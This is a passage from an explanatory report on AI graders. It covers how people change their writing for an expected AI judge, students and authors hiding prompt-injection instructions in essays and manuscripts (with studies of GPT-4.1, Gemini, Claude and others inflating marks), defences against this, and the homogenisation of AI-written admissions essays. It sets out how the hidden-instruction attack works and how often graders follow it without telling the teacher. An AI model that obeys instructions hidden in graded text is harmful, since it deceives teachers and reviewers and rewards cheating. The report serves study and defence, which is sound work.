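The case for this adjustment is that graders may reward length for its own sake, as in the padding example with writers A and B. Comparing captions of equal length removes that reward. But people also wrote different amounts depending on who they expected to judge them, so the comparison is less fair than it looks.

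Suppose that everyone writes 20 characters more for ChatGPT than for a person. Someone who writes a 250-character caption for a person would then have written 270 characters for ChatGPT, and is probably more motivated than someone who writes 250 for ChatGPT. The group writing for a person would therefore get better grades at equal length, even if expecting ChatGPT to judge made nobody's writing worse. The extra characters may also add real detail, which makes a caption more accurate and shows more effort, so adjusting grades for length also removes some of the credit for quality.

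A company that buys captions would care about the unadjusted grades, and the students found no loss on those. ChatGPT's unadjusted grade is firmer evidence of a loss, because it favours the human group.

Almog and colleagues suspect that participants kept captions short for a human judge because they thought a person would prefer concise writing, though the experiment didn't ask participants what they thought each judge wanted. If so, they were wrong, since the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did.

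### Pasted text and effort

Pasting explains why people who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions spent less time writing. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, and the two groups took about the same time when typed captions were compared only with typed ones and pasted only with pasted. These times don't show whether people let ChatGPT write for them or whether doing so made the captions worse.

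Pasting can't explain the lower quality, because the students gave pasted captions higher grades than typed ones. The ChatGPT group pasted more, which raised its average grade from the students. When Almog and colleagues compared typed and pasted captions separately, the difference between the students' grades for the two groups was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT still gave the human group higher grades on both kinds of caption.

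This reasoning relies on pasting, which is a rough measure of outside help. Only 13 of the 208 participants admitted to using a tool such as ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues then offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would attribute any of their captions to ChatGPT. Twenty-nine predicted that it would, including 13 who had never pasted anything. The kind of help also varied, and one participant had only asked ChatGPT why a woman in a picture was using a white umbrella to photograph a cupcake.

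The participants may have had good reason to rely on AI less when the judge was human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that admissions officers give lower ratings to essays they believe AI wrote. AI judges may instead favor AI writing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that does not depend on the candidate's quality.

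Almog and colleagues attribute the lower quality to people caring more about a human's approval. They asked participants how happy a high score from their judge would make them, leaving the money aside. The average answer was 4.41 out of 5 in the human group and 4.09 in the ChatGPT group.

A larger experiment also points to motivation. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. Some expected an AI to judge how effective the message was, and others expected a group of people to judge it. Among volunteers who gave food shortages a lower priority, those who expected an AI spent 36 to 40 seconds less on the message, out of nearly five minutes. Committed volunteers spent about as long for either judge. Paying for quality made people write for longer but did not eliminate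 the difference.

The volunteers also thought an AI would be worse at recognising a good message, which is a sensible reason to polish it less. This belief statistically accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in writing time. But writing time is a doubtful measure of effort, because the time saved in the caption experiment came from pasting. Human readers saw a smaller difference in the messages themselves. Among the less committed volunteers, expecting an AI lowered the readers' ratings by 3.5 points out of 100 without pay and made no detectable difference with pay.

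### The AI assessment effect

People may also change what they tell an AI judge about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, *PNAS*, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical traits and played down intuition and emotion, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. They rated statements about their approach on a scale of 1 to 7. Analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", averaged 6.00 when people expected an AI to assess them and 5.59 when they expected a person to. Intuitive statements, such as "I would go by what felt good to me", averaged 4.20 with an AI assessor and 4.82 with a human one.

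Applicants also present themselves favourably to people, so a later study included a group who described themselves with no assessment in view. Their analytical average was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore shifted people's self-descriptions more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

The same participants returned at least four days later, and some now faced the other kind of assessor. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who hires everyone with an analytical score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job only under AI assessment. That number probably overstates the effect, because some people's scores would cross any fixed cutoff from one sitting to the next even with the same assessor. Real employers also have a limited number of jobs to fill, so if all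 the applicants' scores rise together, the ranking may change much less.

Because the college application was imaginary, Goergen and colleagues also set a task with a real consequence. To get into a pool of research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the traits described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places. The effect was small, but it recurred in all three later experiments that used this task.

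In a field test on Upwork, a website for freelancers, 278 people applied for a job as an event planner. Applicants also described themselves as more analytical when the advertisement named an AI assessor (4.41 against 4.02 on a scale of 1 to 7). Goergen and colleagues could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement, so this result is weaker evidence than the experiments.

### The belief behind the effect

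Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to an everyday assumption that AI values analysis above intuition. In the college study, participants rated how much their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities. The average rating was 5.79 out of 7 for an AI assessor and 4.19 for a human one. Differences in this belief statistically accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in how analytical participants said they were. Since both measures came from the same questionnaire, people may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

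Two experiments therefore tried to change the belief before the ranking task. In the first, some of the people who expected an algorithm had to write down why their expectations about its strengths might be wrong. Their median rank sum was 20, the same as for people who expected a human, while the others who expected an algorithm had a median of 18. In the second, participants wrote down a reason why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical (median 21) than people who expected a human (median 20).

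This is good evidence that beliefs about the judge matter, though the writing exercises may have done more than change beliefs. When Goergen and colleagues tested the first exercise on a separate group, it removed only about half of the difference between what people believed about AI and human assessors, yet in the main experiment it removed the whole difference in self-presentation. Asking people to write about an algorithm's grasp of emotion may simply make them think about emotion. Many participants also dropped out at the writing task. In the first experiment, 196 people left the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups.

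In a sample of 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population, Goergen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on AI literacy or on how often people used AI. The effect was stronger among younger participants.

Abel and colleagues truthfully told one group of unpaid volunteers that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their messages were. These volunteers were 22 percentage points more likely than others judged by AI to think that emotional language and anecdotes would help. But they didn't spend longer writing, and readers didn't rate their messages significantly higher. They also still considered the AI a poor judge, so they apparently doubted that it could recognise emotion even though they accepted that emotion counted.

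### Gaming a grader that exists only in the writer's mind

Gaming a grader normally requires some knowledge of what it rewards, but people who are told that an AI will judge them act on a guess, which may be wrong. Goergen and colleagues did not test whether AI assessors prefer analytical candidates, and they point out that AI systems are becoming able to detect and interpret emotion. AI essay markers may reward other qualities. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three AI models marking 761 psychology essays gave more credit for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. Removing all emotion from an essay would not earn a student a better mark from such a marker.

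A wrong guess about what an AI grader rewards still distorts the score. Suppose an employer needs a social worker with good intuition about people and has a program that measures this perfectly. Applicants who think that programs reward logic will hide their intuition. Their scores will mislead the employer even though the program has no flaw to exploit, so improving it would not help.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which students wrongly believed that an automated grader of short answers only looked for keywords, and often answered badly as a result. A student who tries to game such a grader by listing keywords instead of explaining loses marks, because the grader does more than count keywords.

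### Disclosure rules

Illinois and New York City have laws that require organisations to disclose AI assessment of job candidates. Goergen and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as also requiring that people be told about the system's capabilities and limitations. Participants in these experiments were told almost nothing except that an AI would assess them, so a law that requires only that disclosure can be expected to prompt the same guessing among real applicants.

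Leaving people to guess whether an AI will judge them doesn't solve the problem either. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played assessment games made by the company Equalture without being told who or what was assessing them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adapting their behaviour more, although the correlation was only 0.12. The software did not use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works.

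Klesse advises disclosing the criteria as well as the use of AI, and checking regularly whether candidates are changing their behaviour. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) calls for "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. That recommendation follows naturally from the paper's results, but its experiments changed people's beliefs through writing exercises and never gave them a real list of criteria.

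Orgill and colleagues came closer to a real disclosure in a trial with 155 programming students. They told about half the students that the grader, built on GPT-4, judged the overall meaning of an answer and did not look for keywords. The informed students rated the grader as more accurate, but they were no more willing to let it grade them on a test and did no better on a five-question test afterwards. The activity was short, so a large improvement was unlikely. The researchers also told them that the grader was occasionally wrong and that they could reword a rejected answer. Though honest, this advice also teaches students to try different wordings until one passes.

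Publishing the criteria corrects applicants' wrong guesses about what the grader rewards, but whether this helps depends on how the grader works. It encourages applicants to support their arguments if the program can recognise a well-supported argument, but to use long words if the program counts those. A general label such as e-rater's "organisation" would still leave them guessing what the program measures.

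People adapt somewhat less to an AI assessor when a human makes the final decision. In the last experiment by Goergen and colleagues, one group learned that an AI would assess them in the first stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median rank sum was 19, halfway between 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Employers who leave the final decision to a person therefore still receive applications partly adapted to a machine.

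### From captions and applications to essays

None of these experiments asked anyone to write an essay. A 250-character caption describes something the grader can see and is too short to develop an argument. Most of the evidence on the AI assessment effect comes from rating scales and rankings rather than prose. The effect may carry over fairly directly to personal statements, in which applicants also describe themselves. It is harder to say how it would appear in an essay on the causes of a war. Writers would perhaps use fewer anecdotes and more statistics, but none of these experiments measured that.

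The food bank messages are the closest to essays, since volunteers had to persuade a reader in continuous prose. The results suggest that the effect on effort will depend on how much the writer cares. A candidate whose university place depends on an exam will probably work hard for any grader, but a pupil doing routine homework has less reason to. Many students in the Cambridge project said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work.

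Pupils also differ from the participants because they get marks back over months or years, so they can drop tactics that fail and keep ones that work. The caption writers and job applicants had to act on their first guess. Wrong beliefs about the grader should therefore matter most at the beginning, and in one-off assessments such as job applications. With practice, pupils may learn what the grader rewards and game it more effectively.

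## Hidden instructions in papers graded by language models

A writer who doesn't know what a language model grades highly can try hiding instructions to it in the paper. For example, a student adds a sentence telling the grader what mark to award, in white or microscopic letters. The teacher doesn't see the sentence, but the language model receives it with the rest of the essay. Older tricks against essay scorers, such as padding and rare words, imitated features that good essays tend to have, but a hidden instruction has nothing to do with the quality of the writing, so the essay itself can be bad.

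### Why a grader can mistake an essay for an order

Security specialists call this trick prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt. The model then predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything in that prompt. Nothing in this process inherently separates the teacher's sentences from the student's.

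Older software had a similar fault called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This fix isn't available for a language model, which receives the grading instructions and the essay as one text. Training can make the model more likely to follow the grading instructions instead of any hidden in the essay, but David C thinks the weakness may never disappear completely.

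Grading probably makes it easier for a model to mistake text in an essay for instructions, because a rubric is itself a list of instructions about marks. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to 100 essays from a trial of Estonia's ninth-grade exam and marked them with GPT-4.1, using a prompt with no protection against such tricks. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-grade essays about 18 points, so the instruction closed roughly two-thirds of the average essay's gap to full marks.

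### The Wharton study

Newer models were much harder to fool in a larger test from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, which Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) published in April 2026 as *This is an Excellent Paper*. They used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from the online repository SSRN. The graders gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each of clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality, for a maximum of 10. Wanjura and colleagues anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for increases.

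Each model graded every paper ten times without a hidden instruction and ten times under each of six other conditions, which paired a short or long instruction with one of three positions in the paper. Each bar in the results represents 1,440 gradings, and the frontier models did about 40,000 in total.

Across the three frontier families, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the hidden instructions raised scores by an average of about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a point out of 10. Claude's scores hardly moved, and GPT-5.2's changed too little to matter in practice. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose by more than 10 percentage points in some conditions on the research papers. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, enough to turn a 5 into a 7.

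A university that marks dissertations with Gemini 3 Pro therefore can't rely on the low average. The position of the instruction also mattered a great deal for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini, but each model was most vulnerable to a different position. A school that tested only one position could wrongly conclude that its grader was safe.

The frontier models mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, mentioned it in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini never did. When a grader resists the instruction, the teacher will normally receive a fair mark and a sensible comment, with no sign that the student tried to cheat. If 70 students each tried it once, the teacher could expect to learn of only one attempt. The other students would face no penalty and could try again on the next assignment.

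### A contrary result from Michigan State

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* that graders based on language models remain highly vulnerable, because injected instructions meant to raise a score succeeded more than half of the time.

The Michigan State and Wharton results differ partly because the teams tested different models. The Michigan State team used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, whereas the Wharton result for frontier models comes from larger ones. The Michigan State graders also marked answers to 30 questions instead of whole papers. The Michigan State team tried more varied ways to game the graders, and Wanjura and colleagues had warned that their own simple instructions might understate the danger.

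The two studies also measured success differently. The Michigan State success rate counts any rise in the score, however small, while the Wharton figures are average rises. If 57 of 100 answers each gain one point on a 20-point question, the success rate is 57%, but the average gain is less than 3 percentage points. This can't explain the whole difference in results, because the smallest models in the Michigan State study also had large average gains. The two studies largely agree on the ranking of models. A Claude model was the most resistant in each, and small models were generally the easiest to fool.

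### Manuscripts under review

Specialists review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some of them now give the file to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 manuscripts contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Peking University and Columbia, according to the security writer Schneier in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

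In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review. He found none on four other preprint sites or among published papers. Many of the 18 used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors had copied it from one another. Lin thinks he missed others, because authors can include the text in the version for reviewers and remove it from the public one.

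By November 2026, a hidden prompt had appeared in a published paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher did so after an investigation and said the article had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, found another instruction in a figure in a preprint, but the journal version doesn't contain it.

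One author caught in 2025 planned to withdraw the manuscript, but another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to favour the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took the same view in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. ICML considers it misconduct to hide text that seeks a favourable review, even where reviewers are not allowed to use AI, and compares this to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. It permits hidden text meant only to detect AI use.

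ICML then set such a trap itself for its 2026 conference, where it had assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models altogether. All of them had agreed to this policy. The organisers hid an instruction in every submission for language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews that broke the policy, written by 506 people. A person checked every case. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved.

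In the organisers' trials, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This appears to conflict with the Wharton results. Models may have learned to refuse requests that look dishonest, but not to ignore every instruction inside a document. Another possible explanation is that a general request for a review leaves more room for extra phrases than a rubric with fixed marks. If the first explanation is right, a grader resists an instruction only when it looks illegitimate, and there is still no firm boundary between the teacher's text and the student's.

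Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap mainly catches people who paste a chatbot's review without editing it. In an anonymous survey after the reviewing, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). So a language model may still read hidden text even when AI reviewing is banned.

Traps can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer found the instructions in one paper after converting the file to another format. He assumed that the authors had put them there and initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second one. The organisers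 say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't ask them may still penalise it.

Other organisers have tried using AI reviewers openly. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper for its 2026 meeting. The AI review has no score, so an author who manipulates it can gain only favourable comments. Journals have no common policy. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) calls on publishers to offer editors and reviewers more training.

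### Defences

A school or journal can look for invisible text before a model grades the file. Lin recommends extracting the text directly from the file and comparing it with the text that character-recognition software finds in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the first version are invisible to a human reader. A tool called PhantomLint works this way, but it depends on accurate character recognition and can be expensive to run on many files, as *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) points out. (A reviewer who strips out hidden text also removes any trap that the conference has set.)

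For school essays, a plain-text submission box is an easier way to expose hidden instructions, since it shows every letter in the same size and colour. But GPT-4.1 followed the Estonian instruction when it appeared as ordinary text, so exposing an instruction helps only if a person reads the essay. Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without any instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that just rewording an abstract could raise the AI reviewer's ratings.

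David C warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. Clearly marking where the student's text begins and ends, and telling the model to treat everything in between as material to grade, helps more. In the Michigan State study, similar protective instructions changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but more than 30% of attacks still succeeded on most models.

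Screening each answer with a separate model before grading worked better. The best screener caught 94% of the most familiar kind of attempt but only 78% of the least familiar. Its accuracy figures on the familiar kind imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If 10 of 10,000 students hid an instruction, the screener would flag about nine of them and about 40 honest students. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to look at the answer, but it is far too weak as evidence to establish that a student cheated.

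Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model review the grading transcripts when the stakes are high. Because graders' comments rarely mention a hidden instruction, the reviewing model would also need to see the student's submission.

Choosing a resistant model may help more than any of these additions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also describes large differences between AI reviewers, some of which remain highly vulnerable. Small models were the easiest to fool in both grading studies, though their lower running costs make them attractive to schools with thousands of essays. A school can test its grader by adding instructions to some old essays and comparing the marks with and without them. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

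People still need to read essays whose marks look wrong, including those with unexpected full marks. In the Estonian trial, two human raters each marked 764 twelfth-grade essays and gave full marks only nine times between them. An essay that gets full marks from a program is therefore worth having a teacher read, whether its author hid an instruction, used AI to write it or is exceptionally good.

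A large difference between human and machine marks can also be a sign of a hidden instruction. Karjus and colleagues propose giving each essay one mark from a person and one from a machine, with a moderator to settle large differences. The number of manipulated essays this would catch depends on how large the difference must be. Estonia's upper secondary exam brings in a third reader when two human marks differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of the maximum, the limit on a 27-point scale is 8.1 points. GPT-4.1 already marked ninth-graders' essays about 1.7 points too high, and the hidden instruction added 6.4, so the average manipulated essay would be right at the limit. Many would go undetected, and averaging the two marks would give each of those students about 3 undeserved points. A limit of 4 points would catch far more manipulated essays, but it would also send many honest ones to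 a third reader, because GPT-4.1 normally differed from the human average by about 3 points.

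## AI-written admissions essays and the spread of a uniform style

An applicant can have a chatbot write the whole essay instead of hiding instructions to the grader. In a September 2026 study, Isley and colleagues examined how often applicants do this and whether it helps them, using 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a competitive American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

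### How many applicants used AI

Isley and colleagues checked the essays with GPTZero, a commercial tool that detects stylistic patterns typical of AI text. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it with high confidence as mostly produced by AI.

| Year | Applicants with at least one AI-written essay | Share of all essays |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
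| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the figures up to that year are almost certainly false positives. They show that GPTZero rarely flags human writing, but not how many AI-written essays it misses. Another detector, Pangram, flagged 45.9% of applicants in 2025, so whether AI users were a majority depends on the detector. Both detectors show the steep rise. GPTZero flagged essays from 69.3% of international applicants in 2025, compared with 38.6% of Americans.

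### How officers and an AI evaluator scored the essays

To score so many essays, Isley and colleagues built an automated evaluator on GPT-5 mini. It gave each essay 1 to 5 points for grammar, style, clarity, response to the question, voice, commitment to public service and leadership. Five admissions officers then rated up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written, from applicants with similar backgrounds. Isley and colleagues weighted the seven scores to predict the officers' ratings, much as ETS had fitted e-rater's weights. The weighted score correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70.

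According to this evaluator, the essays improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. Content improved less, and some content scores were already rising before 2022.

Applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted. In 2023 and 2024, each such essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants, and adjusting for about 400 of their characteristics reduced it to 1.5 points. Also adjusting for essay quality brought it to 2.6 points. Applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.3 AI-written essays, so their total reduction was 3.5 to 6 points. Unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain part of it.

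The admissions office did not use detection software, so a penalty for AI use could only come from the readers' own suspicions. In the rating exercise, the officers also rated from 1 to 6 how likely each essay was to be AI-written. Shown one AI-written essay and one human essay, they would have identified the AI-written one about 70% of the time, better than chance but much worse than a commercial detector.

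The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and much lower ratings to those they called "very likely AI", although only 22 of the 460 ratings fell into that category. Suspicion seems to have mattered more than actual AI use. Among essays that drew equal suspicion and had the same score from the evaluator, the officers rated those that GPTZero had classed as AI-written about the same as the others.

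Isley and colleagues caution that essays that seem AI-written may also have weaker content. A vague paragraph about making an impact may lead an officer to suspect AI, but the officer would have disliked it just as much from a human. The evaluator, which scored only the seven qualities, also gave low scores to the essays that officers thought very likely to be AI-written, though not as low as the officers did. After adjustment for the evaluator's score and the applicant's background, officers' quality ratings were still 0.11 points lower on the six-point scale for each step up the suspicion scale. Some of that difference may be due to weaknesses that the officers noticed and the evaluator missed.

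### Measuring homogenisation

A detector can recognise AI-written essays submitted by different applicants because they share patterns. Researchers use the term homogenisation when texts by different authors become more alike in style or ideas. Isley and colleagues did not measure homogenisation, but several experiments on AI-assisted writing have.

The usual measure for a pool of texts is their average pairwise similarity. A program called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A pool of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its homogeneity H is

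H = (sum of the similarities of all pairs)/(n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose three applicants explain why they want to study public policy. Ana writes about a flood, Ben about a bus strike and Chloe about a botched census. The similarity is 0.3 between Ana's essay and Ben's, 0.4 between Ana's and Chloe's, and 0.5 between Ben's and Chloe's, so H is 0.4. A grader gives each essay a 6.

Ana now asks a chatbot for help. It suggests opening with a childhood memory and closing with a promise to serve, and her mark rises to 7. Her new essay is no more similar to the other two than her old one was, so H stays at 0.4. Ben gets the same advice from the same chatbot, and his mark also rises to 7, but the similarity between his essay and Ana's is now 0.6, which raises H to 0.5. Chloe then does the same, and her essay's similarity rises to 0.7 with Ana's and 0.8 with Ben's, which raises H to 0.7.

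Each applicant gained a mark by using the chatbot, whatever the others did, so none of them has a reason to stop. But the three essays are now less varied. If the programme has only one place, the applicants are also still tied for it, as they were at the start.

Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the value of H depends heavily on the encoder and on the length of the texts. They cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and then to longer extracts of up to 150 words, and H rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with an encoder called DeBERTa. Randomly chosen comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa and 0.11 with another encoder, so a single value of H means little without a comparison.

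Length can also create a false trend. On two technical sites of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, answers became longer after ChatGPT's release, which made them appear more alike. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length, similarity rose at least as much. They list research on admissions essays from successive years among the work exposed to this error.

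### Experiments on AI-assisted writing

Randomised experiments give safer evidence, because the groups they compare write at the same time and on the same task. The best-known one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. The stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without AI.

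Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 of these stories. By the original measure, seeing one AI idea made a story 0.56 standard deviations more similar to the others in its group. With the three encoders Liu and Shu tried, the increase was 0.29 to 0.50. The AI-assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, and adjusting for length with DeBERTa left an increase of 0.21, just short of statistical significance.

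Padmakumar and He (2023) studied argumentative essays, which are closer to what applicants write. According to the summary in *PersonaMail* (2026), people who wrote with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, used less varied words and ideas than people who wrote without help, and their essays were more alike.

More recent work shows that the effect depends on what the AI contributes. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to complete "It feels like ..." with a creative metaphor and then explain it. The metaphors described a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film or a messy room. One group worked alone. Another group saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing. A third group came up with a metaphor first and then received suggestions for the explanation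 only.

Dong and Yakura compared each metaphor's embedding with the average embedding of the other metaphors on the same subject in its group. The table shows these similarities, and higher values mean less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

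AI-suggested metaphors made the pool more uniform. They also nearly closed the gap between native speakers and non-native speakers, whose metaphors had been more varied without AI. Writers who thought of their own metaphors and got help only with wording kept almost all of the variety seen without AI. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, these writers were more alike than those who had worked alone. Similarly, an applicant who tells a true story but lets a chatbot phrase it may lose a distinctive style even if the content stays distinctive.

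Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing whether AI had helped. AI-suggested metaphors scored 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation. For novelty and surprise, native speakers' scores rose by almost 5 points, with no detectable gain for non-native speakers. On average, the writers were in much the same position as Ana, Ben and Chloe. But the task was very short, and admissions essays leave more room for personal detail.

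Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no homogenisation in longer student essays. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, only some of whom could use AI, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write about 500 words on it. AI access raised the share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated by 22 percentage points and the essays' quality ratings by 0.45 points out of 10. The average similarity between essays on the same question was 0.788 without AI and only 0.003 higher with it.

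Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions allow many good answers, but Doshi and Hauser found that short stories, which are even more open-ended, converged. The set-up of Contractor and Reyes's experiment may explain their result instead. All the students received the same introductory reading on their topic, so their essays were probably quite similar even without AI. Among the students with access to AI, 56% asked it to explain concepts and only 29% asked it to draft text.

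If AI drafts 29% of the essays in a pool, only about 8% of the pairs consist of two AI-drafted essays. Even if similarity within those pairs rose by 0.05, H would rise by only 0.004 as long as the other pairs stayed the same. In 2025 GPTZero classed 29.4% of the admissions essays as AI-written, so both essays would be classed that way in about 9% of pairs. Doubling the share of AI-written essays would quadruple that figure to about 35%. A pool can therefore seem varied while AI use is spreading and then become uniform quite quickly.

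### Three causes of convergence

Shared writing tools are an established cause of uniformity. In two experiments, one by Doshi and Hauser and one by Dong and Yakura, people randomly assigned access to AI ideas produced more similar work than those without it, probably because a model gives different people similar suggestions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT gave them similar suggestions.

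Using a variety of chatbots may not reduce uniformity much. Dong and Yakura had three models play the part of every writer in their experiment, using details such as age, education and first language. All three produced less varied metaphors than any of the human groups, including the people who had received AI ideas. The most varied set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about three-quarters as diverse as the metaphors of people working alone. Raising the randomness of the output added variety only up to a point, and at the highest setting one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

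Preference training may be one reason why the models' output is so narrow. Imagine a model that opens half its essays with an anecdote and half with a statistic, and raters who prefer the anecdote 55% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices gives anecdotes a slightly higher score. A policy trained only to maximise that score will then open every essay with an anecdote, even though 45% of the raters' choices went the other way. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model, which slows this narrowing. (Models trained on rubric scores can go further and repeat the same phrases.)

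This mechanism follows from how the training works, but the experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Dong and Yakura can't show how much it contributed. They compared people who had a finished model with people who had none, so the narrowness could have come from any stage of the model's training. Researchers are studying where it arises. The bibliography of *The One-Word Census* (2026) includes papers titled *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and *Tracing output homogeneity back to base models*.

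Writers may also converge because they aim at the same grader, even if they share no tool. Coached exam essays are a small-scale example, such as the placement essays at Brooklyn College that all used the same linking words in the same order. The AI assessment effect, in which people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, is weaker evidence of convergence, because a 0.4-point rise in everyone's analytical rating would leave the differences between people as large as before. To isolate the effect of a shared grader, an experiment would have to remove all writing tools, vary only the grader people expect, and measure how similar their essays become.

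### Whether AI judges prefer AI prose

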